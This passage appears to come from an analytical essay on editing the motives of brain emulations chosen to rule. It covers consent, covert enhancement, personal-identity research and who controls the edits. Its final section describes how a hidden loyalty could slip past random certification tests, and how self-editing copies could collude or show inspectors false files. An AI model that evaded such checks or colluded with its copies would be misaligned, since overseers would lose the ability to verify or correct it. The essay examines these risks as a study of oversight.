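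A ruler that always restarts from the same state is also easy to exploit. Human officials who fall for a trick become harder to fool, but an argument that wins over one copy of the ruler will probably win over every later copy, and lobbyists can keep learning what works. The ruler's moral views would stay the same too, so if its makers had overlooked some injustice, experience in office could not teach it to recognize that injustice.

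The makers could let the emulation keep its memories and recertify it at intervals by testing copies of its current state. Running 3,000 one-hour trials after every 1,000 hours in office would take three times as much computing as the governing itself, but the trials would finish in about four seconds if they ran in parallel at a thousand times human speed. A standard of one failure in a million would take 3,000 times as much computing as governing, which might be feasible for a single ruler but would not be for a bureaucracy of millions. The emulation would also have to let its makers copy it and remove it from office if a copy failed.

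## Who has to consent to the editing?

The makers of an emulation could ask the original person for consent before the scan, ask the emulation before the edit, or ask the edited mind afterwards whether it approves. None of these is enough alone, because the original person does not have to live with the edit, the emulation depends on the people asking, and the edit itself may have produced the edited mind's approval.

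### The original's consent

*Uploading Brain into Computer* (Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy, 2018) proposes that the first person uploaded be a volunteer aged 21 to 65 who can prove that they understand the risks. The finalists would live with the research team for as long as the project could afford, which would give them time to back out. Staff and their relatives could not apply, because they might feel pressure to volunteer. The Human Genome Project barred its laboratory staff from donating DNA partly for the same reason. Feygin and colleagues would also consider asking the volunteer's close relatives for consent, because the emulation would remember everything the original knew about friends and family.

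These precautions would make the scan fairer, but they do little to make the edit fairer. The makers won't know which edits they want until they have tested some on copies, so the original could only agree to edits in general. The original also wouldn't have to live with the result. With today's mapping methods, the original would already be dead, and if a gentler method let them survive, they would keep their old character while the emulation lived with the new one.

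Feygin and colleagues ask whether an emulation would have to fulfil a contract "that it had no part in signing". The best argument that the contract binds it is that it would remember signing, along with the original's reasons for doing so. For an edit, the answer mostly doesn't depend on whether the emulation is the same person as the original. A patient who signs a consent form on Monday can refuse the operation on Tuesday, so even if the emulation is the person who signed, it can change its mind about the edit. The contract might still bind it in smaller ways, for example by making it repay a fee or give up its claim to office.

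They also ask whether it would be ethical to terminate an emulation that stopped work because it no longer saw the point. An employer can stop paying a person who quits but can't kill them, and it is hard to see why the original person's signed consent should make it acceptable to terminate the emulation.

### The emulation's consent before the edit

The unedited emulation has the best claim to decide, because the makers want to change its settled motives. Bostrom and Shulman hold that if an AI is capable of giving informed consent, nobody should put it to work without that consent. Changing an emulation's character seems to need consent at least as much.

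The makers could avoid asking for consent by editing the scan before running it, when no emulation exists to refuse. They might compare this to choosing the genes of an unborn child, but it would be more like operating on a sleeping patient. The scan of an adult's brain already contains that adult's settled views, including views about being changed, whereas an unborn child has no wishes yet.

If the makers do ask, even a decent candidate may say no. In 2008, Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin found that healthy young adults were reluctant to take drugs that would enhance traits they saw as fundamental to who they are. *Moral attitudes and willingness to induce cognitive enhancement and repair* (Medaglia, Yaden and colleagues, 2018) drew on that research to list such traits, including kindness, empathy and self-confidence, and less central ones, including reflexes, rote memory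 and ability at maths. An emulation's makers would therefore most want to change the kind of trait that people were least willing to change. The 2008 study also found that people's moral approval of an enhancement predicted whether they wanted it to be legal rather than whether they would take it, so a candidate might think that rulers should have the edit and still not want it.

This reluctance may not be universal. Medaglia and colleagues asked 894 people about an imaginary brain stimulation device with no side effects. Half rated how likely they would be to use it on themselves, and half on somebody else. People were generally no less willing to change central traits than peripheral ones, and they were especially willing to change central traits in others. The overall gap between changing others and changing oneself was small, about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale, and nobody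 was choosing for a real person. Still, the result suggests that makers may be a little too willing to make edits they would not want themselves.

The emulation would also depend on its makers for its hardware, its companionship and everything it knew about the edit. Bostrom and Shulman expect employers, religious authorities, political movements and friends to pressure digital minds to change their motives. They also worry that governments will force minds to become loyal to whoever is in charge. That danger seems greatest for an emulation that will be given power, because so many people would want its loyalty. An emulation that agreed to become fairer couldn't easily check whether the edit had also made it fonder of the government that paid for it.

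### Asking until a copy agrees

If the emulation refuses, the makers can go back to the saved state, which has no memory of the conversation, and ask again in different words or with a friendlier interviewer. If they keep trying, a copy may eventually say yes, and they can edit that one.

A yes obtained this way is almost no evidence that the candidate is willing. The table assumes that half of all candidates are willing, that a willing candidate agrees to 95 per cent of requests and an unwilling one to 1 per cent, and that the makers report only that a copy agreed.

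| Copies asked | Chance that at least one copy of an unwilling candidate agrees | Chance that a candidate who "agreed" is willing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 99% |
| 10 | 10% | 91% |
| 100 | 63% | 61% |
| 300 | 95% | 51% |

After 300 requests, the reported consent is barely more informative than a coin toss. If the copies ran in parallel at a thousand times human speed, 300 ten-minute conversations would take less than a second.

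The makers could also use the failed conversations to improve their pitch. Bostrom and Shulman warn that experiments on exact copies could reveal a mind's psychological weaknesses, and that an attack perfected on a few copies would work on all the others. Once the makers found a script that nearly always worked, they could start a fresh copy, ask it once and truthfully record that it had agreed the first time it was asked.

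The makers might ask 300 copies of an emulated mind to consent to editing and find that only one agrees. Even if each copy is a separate mind that can consent for itself, and the makers edit only the one that agreed, its consent is not informed unless they tell it that the other 299 refused. Those copies have the same memories and values, so its answer may have depended on how the request was worded. Most people would want to know that before they signed anything. If the copy still agrees after hearing about the refusals, its consent carries more weight.

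Asking many copies of an emulated mind for consent could be more reliable than any human signature, if the makers did it honestly. They could put one neutral request to 100 copies and go ahead only if nearly all of them agreed. An outside body would have to approve the wording in advance and keep a record of every request, and the makers would have to accept a refusal as final. The makers would also have obligations to the 100 copies, for the same reasons that they have obligations to copies made for testing.

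### Approval afterwards

An edited mind may say it is glad of the change only because the edit made it glad. An edit that made an emulation more agreeable would probably lead it to approve of the edit, and of almost anything else its makers had done. Bostrom and Shulman describe the same problem for people who choose to alter their own motives. Such people may fail to foresee the drawbacks, and their new motives may then keep them from wanting to go back.

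This objection may be too broad, since it also applies to upbringing. Adults who are grateful that their parents taught them to be honest are grateful partly because of that teaching, and nobody dismisses their gratitude for that reason. But people can reject what they were brought up to believe, and many do. To find out whether edited minds can do the same, the makers could look at the copies from their trials, since some edits will have made copies worse. If the worse copies were just as pleased with their new characters, approval is worthless as evidence. Disapproval would be stronger evidence, because an edited mind that wants its old motives back has reached that view despite whatever the edit did to make it content.

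The Dutch patient whose stimulator made him manic gave a better kind of approval, because he chose to have the current turned back on while it was off and could not affect his judgement. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that, similarly, an earlier saved state of a digital mind could observe the effects of a change and then approve or veto it. The makers would run the edited copy for a while, then start an unedited copy and let the two spend time together.

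An unedited copy of the candidate can judge the edit without having been influenced by it, but it still has the faults the edit was supposed to remove. A callous candidate might see its kinder copy as weak and veto the change. If so, the makers should accept the veto and find another candidate, which is a small loss compared with overruling the only judge the edit hasn't influenced. The edited copy may object to the veto, since by then it is a running mind that may want to stay as it is. What the makers owe it depends partly on whether it is still the person who gave consent.

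### Power in return for enhancement

The makers will probably offer power on condition that the emulation accepts the edit, as Gordon and Ragonese would offer cognitive enhancement on condition that people accept moral enhancement. Conditions on power are normal. Many countries require ministers to give up business interests, and officials who handle secrets have to accept vetting. But the formal conditions can be very light. Feygin and colleagues point out that an American president only has to meet age, residence and citizenship requirements. They think this may work in a large country with some checks on power, but they would not choose the first upload by popular election. If a ruler faces fewer checks than a president, there is more reason to demand good character.

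No country requires its ministers to change their personalities, though. A minister who sells her shares to take office can buy others when she leaves, but an emulation that leaves office will still have its edited character. A fair offer would let it return to its old motives when it gave up power, if it still wanted to.

Drug treatment offered to offenders is a closer comparison. Several American states, starting with California in 1996, have made hormonal treatment a condition of parole for some sex offenders. Whether such an offer is coercive depends largely on what happens to a prisoner who refuses. The offer gives him an extra choice if refusing means serving the rest of a just sentence, but it is a threat if the authorities lengthen his sentence for refusing.

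A court sets a prisoner's sentence, usually before anyone offers him treatment, but an emulation's makers would control both the offer and the consequences of refusing it. If they switch off candidates who refuse, agreeing is no more meaningful than handing a wallet to a robber. Creating an emulation only to fill the office would not entitle them to switch it off for refusing, even if it would otherwise never have existed, just as parents who had a child only to run the family business would not be entitled to kill the child for refusing. Before they mention the edit, the makers should guarantee a decent life to every candidate who refuses, and someone else should hold the money for its hardware.

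Even an offer that doesn't coerce can attract the wrong candidates. Someone who badly wants to rule will accept almost any edit, perhaps intending to reverse it later, while a modest person may turn down both the edit and the power. The makers could weaken this effect by asking several candidates to accept the edit with no promise of power, then choosing a ruler from those who agreed.

### Compulsory and covert enhancement

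When Persson and Savulescu called for compulsory enhancement in 2008, they compared it to education and to fluoride in drinking water. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, quotes their argument that the people who most need moral enhancement are the least likely to want it. According to *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement*, they defended compulsion again in 2013 but have since moved away from it.

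The bioethicist Parker Crutchfield went further in 2019, arguing that if moral bioenhancement ought to be compulsory, it should also be covert. He reasoned that a compulsory programme would be a matter of public health, and that a secret programme would serve the values of public health ethics, including liberty and equality, better than an open one.

It would be easy to edit a paused emulation without its knowledge, but the emulation then couldn't report side effects or ask anyone to reverse the edit. If it found out later, perhaps by gaining access to its own records, it would have good reason to distrust its makers and its own feelings, which would be dangerous if it already had power.

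The philosopher Vojin Rakić argues that moral enhancement should be voluntary because compulsion would take away the freedom to act morally on purpose, which he considers essential to human existence. His position is much easier to accept for emulations than for the public. Persson and Savulescu wanted compulsion because anyone who refused might still get hold of a terrible weapon, but an emulation that refuses an edit can be kept out of positions of power. Compulsion would be worth considering only if the emulation was about to gain power anyway, for instance because a rival had stolen a copy. In that case its makers would probably be unable to edit it.

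Sirgiovanni and Garasic (2020), in *The moral bioenhancement of psychopaths*, describe Baccarini and Malatesti's argument that coercing psychopaths into moral enhancement is justified if it follows from reasons in the psychopath's own beliefs and preferences. An emulation's makers could make a similar argument to a candidate that dreads becoming a tyrant but refuses the edit that would prevent it. But they would have a stake in their judgment of what its values imply, and the candidate might be refusing because it distrusts the edit. *Biomedical moral enhancement for psychopaths* adds that forcing treatment on offenders seems more acceptable because the state already imposes punishment on them. That reason doesn't apply to an emulation that has done nothing wrong.

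### The freedom to fall

Harris objects to losing the freedom to do wrong, as well as to compulsion. In Milton's *Paradise Lost*, God says he made humans "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris takes this to mean that God could have made falling impossible, but only by taking away our freedom. He argues that people who know what is good still have to choose to do it, and that "there is no virtue in doing what you must". He says he would not wish to give up freedom to survive, although he admits he might lack the courage when the time came.

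Persson and Savulescu reply that moral enhancement would strengthen people's motives without forcing their choices. They want people to feel more sympathy when there is reason to, such as when someone is suffering. They believe women already have a greater capacity for sympathy than men on average, and nobody thinks women are less free.

Savulescu and Persson (2012), in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, also defended a much more intrusive intervention, an imagined computer that monitors everyone's mental states and can alter them within nanoseconds without anyone noticing. It intervenes only when somebody is about to commit a grossly immoral act, such as murder, torture or rape, and makes that person change their mind or forget the idea. It does not prevent petty theft, because they hold that interfering with freedom is bad in itself and justified only when it prevents something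 worse.

The thought experiment builds on a 1969 paper by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Suppose a device in your brain would stop you from making a wrong decision, but you make the right one for your own reasons, so the device never acts. Persson and Savulescu think you deserve as much praise as somebody without the device. Harris compares your situation to sitting in a locked room without knowing it is locked, where you are not free to leave. Persson and Savulescu answer that you stay freely if you stay because you want to and never try the door.

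Harris also says that the machine would stop people from learning from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu reply that people could still learn from lesser wrongs, such as tax evasion, and that nothing anyone learns by torturing a child could justify the torture. Harris complains that nobody could review or challenge the machine, and they answer that an elected assembly could review it. But they would permanently forbid some acts, and the machine would step in if members of the assembly tried to permit them. A mistake in those permanent bans could therefore never be corrected. Bostrom and Shulman advise against early, permanent choices for this reason, especially those that remove the will to reverse them.

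Other critics focus on what the machine does to people who never set it off. *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment* argues that people could no longer fairly praise themselves or anyone else for not committing murder, since nobody could tell whether the machine had intervened. *Better living through chemistry* uses Philip Pettit's idea that freedom means not being dominated by someone else. On that view the machine makes people unfree even if it never acts, just as a slave with a kind master is still a slave. In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) returns to the question of whether anything can count as moral enhancement if it stops people from choosing to try to be good.

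Persson and Savulescu doubt that anyone will build the God Machine in the foreseeable future. Something similar would be more feasible for a single emulation, since overseers could read and overwrite its state, but nobody knows how to recognise a decision to commit an atrocity in the activity of billions of neurons. Overseers could also use a log of interventions to check whether the emulation had behaved well by itself, which answers the objection about praise. Some candidates might consent to such a system more readily than to an edit, because their characters would stay the same.

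Leaving the ruler's motives alone is also this mechanism's weakness. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* points out that blocking someone's actions is not moral enhancement on Douglas's definition, because the person may still have the same bad motives. A ruler with bad motives would look for cruelties that the mechanism didn't block, such as a budget that let a distant region starve. A strict ban on killing innocent people might also stop a decent ruler from defending its country, because almost every war kills some of them.

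The freedom to fall, meaning the freedom to do wrong, is worth less in a ruler than in a private person. When Harris says he would put freedom above survival, he is speaking of his own survival, but if a ruler does wrong, its subjects suffer most. Pettit's idea supports the same conclusion, because people under a ruler that nobody can restrain are unfree even if it never harms them. A candidate that refuses any restraint can keep its freedom by staying out of office.

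## Would the edited mind still be the person it copies?

An emulation's makers can tell the public that it copies someone whose friends, work and past conduct are well known. If they then edit its motives, people may ask whether it is still that person. The question can be about numerical identity, which is being one and the same individual, or qualitative identity, which is being alike. Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues give everyday examples in *One—But Not the Same*. Twins may be alike, but they are two people. A friend who comes home from a life-changing semester abroad may be "not the same person I used to know", although she is still the same individual.

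Copying raises the question of numerical identity. If a thousand copies start from one saved state, each remembers the original's wedding and behaves as she would, but they can't all be numerically identical to her, because they are separate from one another. Editing mainly raises the question of qualitative identity. If the makers change a running emulation's temper, it seems to remain the same individual with a different temper. Someone who says an edited emulation "isn't her" may be objecting to the copying, in which case they would have to say the same of an unedited one. To judge what an edit does, we should compare the edited emulation with an unedited one.

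Philosophers disagree about whether a person survives being copied. David DeGrazia holds that each of us is a human animal that lasts as long as its body stays alive, so no emulation could be the original, edited or not. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which philosophers considered an imaginary machine that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies.

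### Connectedness and continuity

The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the psychological links between earlier and later selves matter more than numerical identity. Parfit (1973) called a link direct if it joins an experience to a memory of it, an intention to the action that carries it out, or two expressions of the same lasting trait. There is "connectedness" when particular direct links hold over time, and "continuity" when a chain of them does. A woman of 80 may remember nothing of a certain day when she was ten, but she has continuity of memory with that child if on every day in between she could remember the day before.

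Parfit (1976), in *Lewis, Perry, and what matters*, argues that the relations that matter in survival can hold to different degrees and can link one person to several successors, while identity is all-or-nothing and can't. On this view, a thousand faithful copies could each give the original most of what she wants from survival, and an edited copy could give her somewhat less.

Before the edit, an emulation of a woman who fell out with her brother over a will might want an apology and plan to leave his children nothing. Afterwards, she would remember the quarrel word for word but no longer want to punish anyone for it. She would keep all her memories but lose a trait and never carry out her plan. Parfit's account implies that she would still be strongly connected to her old self, much like someone who has forgiven a brother in the ordinary way.

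Anyone who accepts that a scan can carry on a person's life cannot consistently deny that the edited mind is the same person just because the makers imposed the change, while ordinary forgiveness grows out of a person's own thoughts. Parfit required the links between a person's earlier and later mental states to have "the right cause", but he allowed that any cause might do. If only normal causes count, the edit does break a link, but so did the scan that produced the emulation.

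Repeated edits are a bigger problem. Suppose each edit preserves 90 per cent of the direct psychological links. After seven edits fewer than half remain, and after 20 only about 12 per cent do. Each version is strongly connected to the one before, so continuity never breaks, but the last version has little in common with the first.

### The Russian nobleman

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates. As a socialist, he wants to give the land to the peasants, but he expects his ideals to fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and makes her promise to refuse even if he asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as no longer existing. In middle age he asks her to revoke the document. Parfit thinks she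 might plausibly feel that he can't release her from a promise she made to the young man. Parfit does not claim that the young man and the middle-aged man are numerically different people.

An emulation could make a similar arrangement with its overseers by telling them, before it takes office, to refuse any later request to lift its limits. This doesn't depend on any theory of identity, because people can want to restrict their later choices while expecting to remain the same person, as when a man gives a friend his car keys before a party.

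But a ruthless candidate could say, as the nobleman did, that this trait is essential to him and that the makers should regard him as dead if they edit it out. Most people would probably take this less seriously than the nobleman's request, because they approve of removing ruthlessness.

### Decline and improvement

The philosopher Kevin Tobia tested this suspicion in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect* (2015). He gave 140 people either Parfit's story or a reversed version, in which the young man wants to keep the land from the peasants and fears that he will become generous. Participants rated whether the old man was the same person and could release his wife from her promise, on a scale from 1 (the same person) to 7 (a different one). The average rating was 3.63 when the old man had lost his socialist ideals and 2.85 when he had acquired them.

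In a separate experiment, another 140 people read about Phineas Gage. Half read that a kind man became cruel after the accident, and half that a cruel man became kind. The average ratings were 3.26 for the change to cruelty and 2.61 for the change to kindness. Both stories described the same amount of change, so that can't explain the difference in ratings. But all four averages are below the midpoint of 4, so people generally leaned towards saying he was the same person.

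Tobia sees two ways to interpret the finding that people's judgments of identity depend on whether a change is for better or worse. If the direction of a change is irrelevant to identity, then people's reactions to famous cases like Gage's are poor evidence about identity, because direction partly drives those reactions. If direction does matter, then whether someone is the same person depends partly on values. The first reading is more plausible. A man who becomes cruel still owes his taxes, and it would be odd if that debt depended on whether we approved more of his earlier self.

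### Morality as the core of a person

Other experiments compare moral change with different kinds of change. In *The essential moral self* (2014), Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols told 148 Americans about Jim, who receives replacement brain tissue after a car accident. People rated their agreement that he was still Jim, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average was 2.3 if his mind was unchanged, 2.7 if he could no longer recognise objects, 3.7 if he had lost his memories or all his desires, and 4.8 if he had lost his conscience.

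In one study, 209 people imagined pills that each permanently remove one trait, and rated how much a person would change, from 0 to 100 per cent. Removing a moral trait averaged 61 per cent, compared with 52 for other personality traits and 39 for memories. Forgetting how to ride a bicycle scored 20. Losing empathy scored 64, but losing psychopathy scored 74, the highest of all the moral traits. By these ratings, an editor who cured a callous candidate would be making one of the largest changes to who he is, even though it would be an improvement.

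In another of their studies, 79 people imagined meeting a friend after 40 years. On average, they judged that moral changes for the worse, such as becoming cruel or selfish, altered his "true self" by about 65 per cent, and that changes for the better, such as becoming honest or generous, altered it by about 60. This agrees with Tobia's finding that decline counts for more, but the gap is small, so moral enhancement may disturb people's sense of who someone is nearly as much as corruption does.

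People may judge imaginary strangers differently from those they love, so Strohminger and Nichols (2015) surveyed 248 relatives and friends of patients with one of three diseases. Frontotemporal dementia often damages moral behaviour, Alzheimer's disease mainly damages memory, and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) mainly damages movement. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how far the patient was still the same person underneath. The average rating was 2.99 for frontotemporal dementia, 3.37 for Alzheimer's and 4.22 for ALS, although the diseases impaired daily life about equally.

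In a statistical model of all three groups, moral change was by far the strongest predictor of how much a patient seemed to have lost their identity (a standardised coefficient of 0.73, where 1 would be very strong). Memory loss had no measurable effect. The more a patient seemed like a different person, the worse the relationship had become. These are correlations among volunteers from online support groups, mostly the patients' wives. A wife whose husband has become cold may call him a stranger to express hurt. But if the result holds for emulations, the original's family may find a copy with perfect memories and new motives harder to accept than a forgetful one.

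### Are these studies about identity at all?

*Nothing Personal* (2018), by Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom, argues that many such experiments fail to separate similarity from identity. Someone who says that Gage is "a different person" may mean only that he has changed a great deal. Schwenkler and colleagues tested this objection by repeating two of the experiments and also asking how many people the story described, not counting doctors and other bystanders. The ratings in the table run from 1 (the same person) to 7 (not the same person).

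| Story | Average rating | Share who counted one person |
|---|---|---|
| Phineas changes from cruel to kind | 2.65 | 93% |
| Phineas changes from kind to cruel | 3.32 | 92% |
| Jim's mind is unchanged | 1.93 | 86% |
| Jim has no memories | 2.73 | 91% |
| Jim has no conscience | 3.22 | 93% |

The ratings followed much the same pattern as in the earlier experiments, although the difference between losing memories and losing a conscience was no longer statistically significant. The counts hardly varied, with roughly nine in ten people thinking the story was about one man whatever had happened to his character.

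De Freitas and colleagues (2018) defend the earlier research, arguing that the simplest explanation of the findings is that people believe moral goodness defines a person. Urminsky and Bartels add that the number of features two selves share isn't always the best predictor of whether people see them as continuous. This is fair criticism of a crude idea of similarity, but it doesn't explain why people who say that Jim is no longer Jim still count only one man.

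The objection seems right, at least for these two experiments. They show that people care more about moral character than about most other things when they decide whether they still know someone, but not that moral change ends one person and creates another. Whether they still know someone is closer to what the public will want to know about a ruler.

Taylor, Kalbach and Rose report three studies in which people's judgements of whether someone was still the same person depended directly on whether that person had kept their purpose in life, rather than on their moral character. If they are right, people might accept a heavily edited emulation as the same person as long as it kept doing the work they associated with her. The answer may also depend on who is judging. *Investigating the Moral Self*, an abstract, reports that people with more psychopathic traits give morality less weight, or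 even no extra weight, when they judge identity. A callous candidate might therefore agree to a moral edit because he doesn't think it would change anything important about him.

### Becoming more oneself

Moral enhancement might even bring someone closer to who they really are. Strohminger, Knobe and Newman (2017) describe a common belief that only some of a person's desires belong to their "true self". Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) describe experiments in which adults said that another person's true self was morally good. On this view, removing an emulation's spite would bring her closer to her true self. Tobia suggests that if Gage had become kinder, his friends might have said that he had finally found his good self. He also cites a *Star Trek* episode in which a machine splits Captain Kirk into a good man and a bad one. The crew call the good one "Captain Kirk" and the bad one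 "the impostor", though both differ from the original.

The belief that an edit has brought out someone's true self is a poor guide for editors, because almost any team would believe this about its own edits. Strohminger and Nichols cite evidence that whether people attribute a moral change to someone's true self depends on their own moral views. Makers who value obedience could make an emulation more obedient and sincerely believe that they had brought out the real person, while their opponents called it brainwashing.

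Narrative accounts base identity on the person's own story. In *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), the philosopher Marya Schechtman argued that people make themselves who they are by understanding their lives as a story. She added that the story has to fit the facts and that the person has to be able to explain its parts when asked. DeGrazia, who thinks that numerical identity is biological, uses narrative identity to judge enhancement. He holds that people who deliberately change their personalities can remain authentic if they do so autonomously and honestly.

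An edited emulation could meet these conditions. It might say, "I was vindictive, I was afraid of what I would do in office, and I asked them to change me." An emulation edited in secret could not meet them, because its story would leave out the reason for its new feelings. The narrative view therefore gives the makers a reason, apart from consent, to disclose edits. Its weakness is that people are good at telling smooth stories about themselves, and an edited mind may sincerely explain away a change that its makers never intended. So although a coherent story is good evidence that the emulation accepts its past, it is weak evidence that the edit worked as planned.

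### Consent, property and office

If an edit created a numerically new person, that person would not have agreed to anything or be bound by earlier promises. Few people seem to believe that edits do this, judging by how they counted Jim and Phineas. A more practical problem is that instructions written before an edit will often apply only after the mind has changed. Doctors face a similar problem with advance directives, in which patients say how they want to be treated if they lose the ability to decide. The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium* on a later paper by Tobia reports the argument that if these directives lapse when patients are "no longer themselves", they will never apply. An instruction such as "restore my saved state if I start lying to you" would be equally useless if the edited or corrupted mind could disown it as somebody else's wish.

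The law can decide who owns property without settling whether a change of character makes someone a different person. Tobia notes that Gage still seems to own the same house and owe the same taxes after the accident, and that the old nobleman is still his wife's husband. He suggests that the law could treat two selves as the same for these purposes even if they were different in some deeper sense. The same rule should cover debts and crimes, since otherwise a ruler could escape punishment by editing itself. Copying is a much harder case than editing, because a thousand copies can't each own the original's whole house. The law would have to choose one owner or divide the house among them.

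Political office depends much more on character. If voters elect a woman because she is stubborn about corruption and her makers make her more agreeable a month later, the voters haven't chosen that version, even if she is numerically the same person. Politicians can lose much of their mandate without any change of identity, for example by joining another party. The fairest order is to edit the emulation first, publish what changed and then let people decide. Any later edit to its motives should need fresh approval, including edits that sound like improvements, which the public may be more willing to overlook, as people were when the nobleman became generous.

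### How edits use up a reputation

Salamon considers emulations a "relatively known quantity" because we know about both the particular original and human beings in general. Editing an emulation makes both kinds of knowledge less reliable as a guide to it, though at different rates.

Suppose the original person had 10,000 chances in her adult life to profit by cheating someone and never took one. If those occasions count as independent trials, her true failure rate is unlikely to exceed 3 in 10,000. The makers then raise several traits in her emulation, each from average to two standard deviations above it, which puts the emulation in the top 2.3 per cent of people for each trait. Suppose each trait played a part in a random 30 per cent of the occasions. Those occasions no longer count as evidence about the edited copy, because it might act differently in them. The last column shows how many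 of the world's eight billion people score at least as high on all the edited traits, if the traits are unrelated.

| Traits edited | Occasions that still count | Breaches per 10,000 decisions still plausible | People who match on the edited traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 3 | Everyone |
| 1 | 7,000 | 4 | 182 million |
| 2 | 4,900 | 6 | 4.1 million |
| 4 | 2,401 | 12 | 2,100 |
| 6 | 1,176 | 26 | 1 |

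After one edit, most of her record still counts, and psychologists could study millions of people with a similar trait. After six, only about an eighth of the record remains, and there may be nobody with the same combination to study. These numbers are invented, and real traits often go together, so the last column would probably shrink more slowly. Smaller edits would leave many more people to study. If the makers raised each of the six traits by one standard deviation instead of two, about 128,000 people would still match. Salamon warned that editing brains to make them cleverer can quickly make them inhuman, and the warning applies here too.

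New trials would only partly replace the lost evidence, because an emulation, unlike the original person, will often have reason to think that somebody is staging its experiences.

Competition could make the losses hard to notice. Shulman warns that rival groups of emulations might have to adopt risky changes that raise productivity while somewhat damaging sanity or values, until earlier generations would see the result as worthless. Each version differs only slightly from the last, so no single step has to look alarming. Anyone judging an edited emulation should therefore compare it with the first saved state, and with what people remember of the original, rather than with the previous version.

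## Who would control the editing, and what could replace it?

Whoever edits an emulation's motives before it gains power would have great power too, because they would decide what it wants. The methods that could make an emulation fairer could also make it loyal to the people using them, and outsiders might not be able to tell the difference. Suppose a company's engineers make an emulation fair in every decision except the one in 10,000 where the company has a stake. A certifier who tested it on 3,000 randomly chosen decisions would have only a 26 per cent chance of including at least one of these. Tests about the company might expose the bias, but the emulation could instead be loyal to a party or an investor that nobody thought to ask about.

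Control over the editing could outlast any human dictatorship, because dictators die and their successors argue about what they would have wanted. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* describes how emulation could preserve entire minds for people to keep consulting about new choices, with digital error correction to prevent the copies from decaying. That could protect a democratic constitution or one group's wishes, depending on who did the editing.

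### Who might hold the tools

A private firm may well be the first to edit emulations, and it would have little commercial reason to make them good rulers. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson expects most emulations to be copies of the best few hundred people, with each copy working for a few hours and then ending or retiring. Customers would pay them for speed and accuracy, and wouldn't care how they might behave after ten years in office.

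Outsiders could check a firm's edits in a way that is impossible with living people. If the firm published the edit and gave an inspector a copy of the mind saved before it, the inspector could apply the edit and compare the result with the mind about to take office. An exact match would rule out any secret change between those two points. The comparison would not show how the published edit affects conduct, or whether somebody had tampered with the scan earlier. The firm would probably also resist handing over a file that contains the original person's private memories and that competitors would want to steal.

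A government could force firms to accept this check and then refuse it for its own emulations on grounds of national security. Shulman suggested a way for two governments to inspect each other without mutual trust. Each would contribute copies of its own emulations to a joint team, which would run inside an open-source program that protects it from tampering. Any one member could raise the alarm. Messages would be short and public so that nobody could hide a code in them, and regular resets would stop the inspectors from carrying secrets back to their governments. But inspectors can only examine the computers they know about, and a government could keep a saved state on a hidden disk.

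An international body would have the most motivated inspectors, because each member would look for tampering by the others. But it would not protect people from faults that all its members liked. Many governments would agree on a ruler with a deep dislike of rebellion. If one group gained control of a worldwide body, no outside government would remain to object.

If the emulation edited itself, its makers' interests would matter less, but Shulman's reasoning suggests that it would still make its copies loyal to one another. An emulation that makes two copies and cares equally about both will want each to care about the other as much as about itself. Even a selfish emulation has this motive, and the result could be a bloc of copies that puts itself ahead of everybody else. Inspectors could rely on comparing files only until the emulation controlled its own hardware, because it could then show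 them whatever it liked. An international body seems the safest of the four options, provided that the people who design an edit don't also approve it.

### Rivals who cut corners

Careful rules are hard to keep if breaking them brings an advantage. Shulman expects cheap copying to push emulations' wages down until they barely cover the cost of hardware. A group of emulations that fell slightly behind could no longer afford to run, so he thinks rivals might adopt changes that raise productivity but put sanity or values at risk. A country could ban such changes, but others might quickly outgrow it, and its government might drop the ban to keep up.

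This pressure is stronger the faster economies grow. If emulations doubled a country's output every four weeks, a country that delayed this growth by 12 weeks to test its edits would have an eighth of the output of a rival that didn't, for as long as both kept growing at that rate. At 3 per cent a year, the same delay would leave it less than 1 per cent behind. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib, thinks one in a million is a generous estimate of the chance that emulations would make the world economy double every month. He expects faster growth to meet more and more obstacles, such as planning rules and scarce natural resources. Hanson replies that people could have said the same before farming and industry, which both raised growth enormously. Caplan's doubts are reasonable, but a government may abandon its rules merely because it fears that a rival will grow that fast.

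*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concludes that open development would be safer if people can secure the computers that run emulations, but might be more dangerous if those computers are always easy to break into. The paper tentatively favours openness, because some arguments suggest that good security is possible. An emulation's makers could publish their software and edits, so that others could look for hidden loyalties, while keeping the saved states secret. However, a single successful theft would expose those states.

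Eckersley and Sandberg also think, though with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because the first population of emulations would then be larger. Scanning that early would leave editors with few useful tools, so the choice of whom to scan would matter even more.

### Choosing whom to copy

Feygin and colleagues propose a three-stage selection process. Applicants from around the world would first give their age, medical history and reasons for wanting to be uploaded. Those who passed would fill in questionnaires about their personality, values and intelligence, which the researchers would make slightly tedious to put off the half-hearted. The finalists would then live together under observation. Their ideal candidate is happy, charitable and averse to conflict, cares about people in general and has little interest in power. The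 first upload should also know AI research well, because developing safeguards would be the most urgent task. If possible, the researchers would upload a whole team of AI safety researchers at once, in case one of them went wrong.

Selection could achieve a lot even with crude tests. If a test correlated with the desired trait at only 0.31, as integrity tests do with job performance, the top scorer among 1,000 volunteers would on average be about one standard deviation above the typical volunteer in that trait. That equals five successful edits of 0.2 standard deviations each, and the selected brain would already have worked well for decades. But there would still be about a one in seven chance that the top scorer was below average in the trait.

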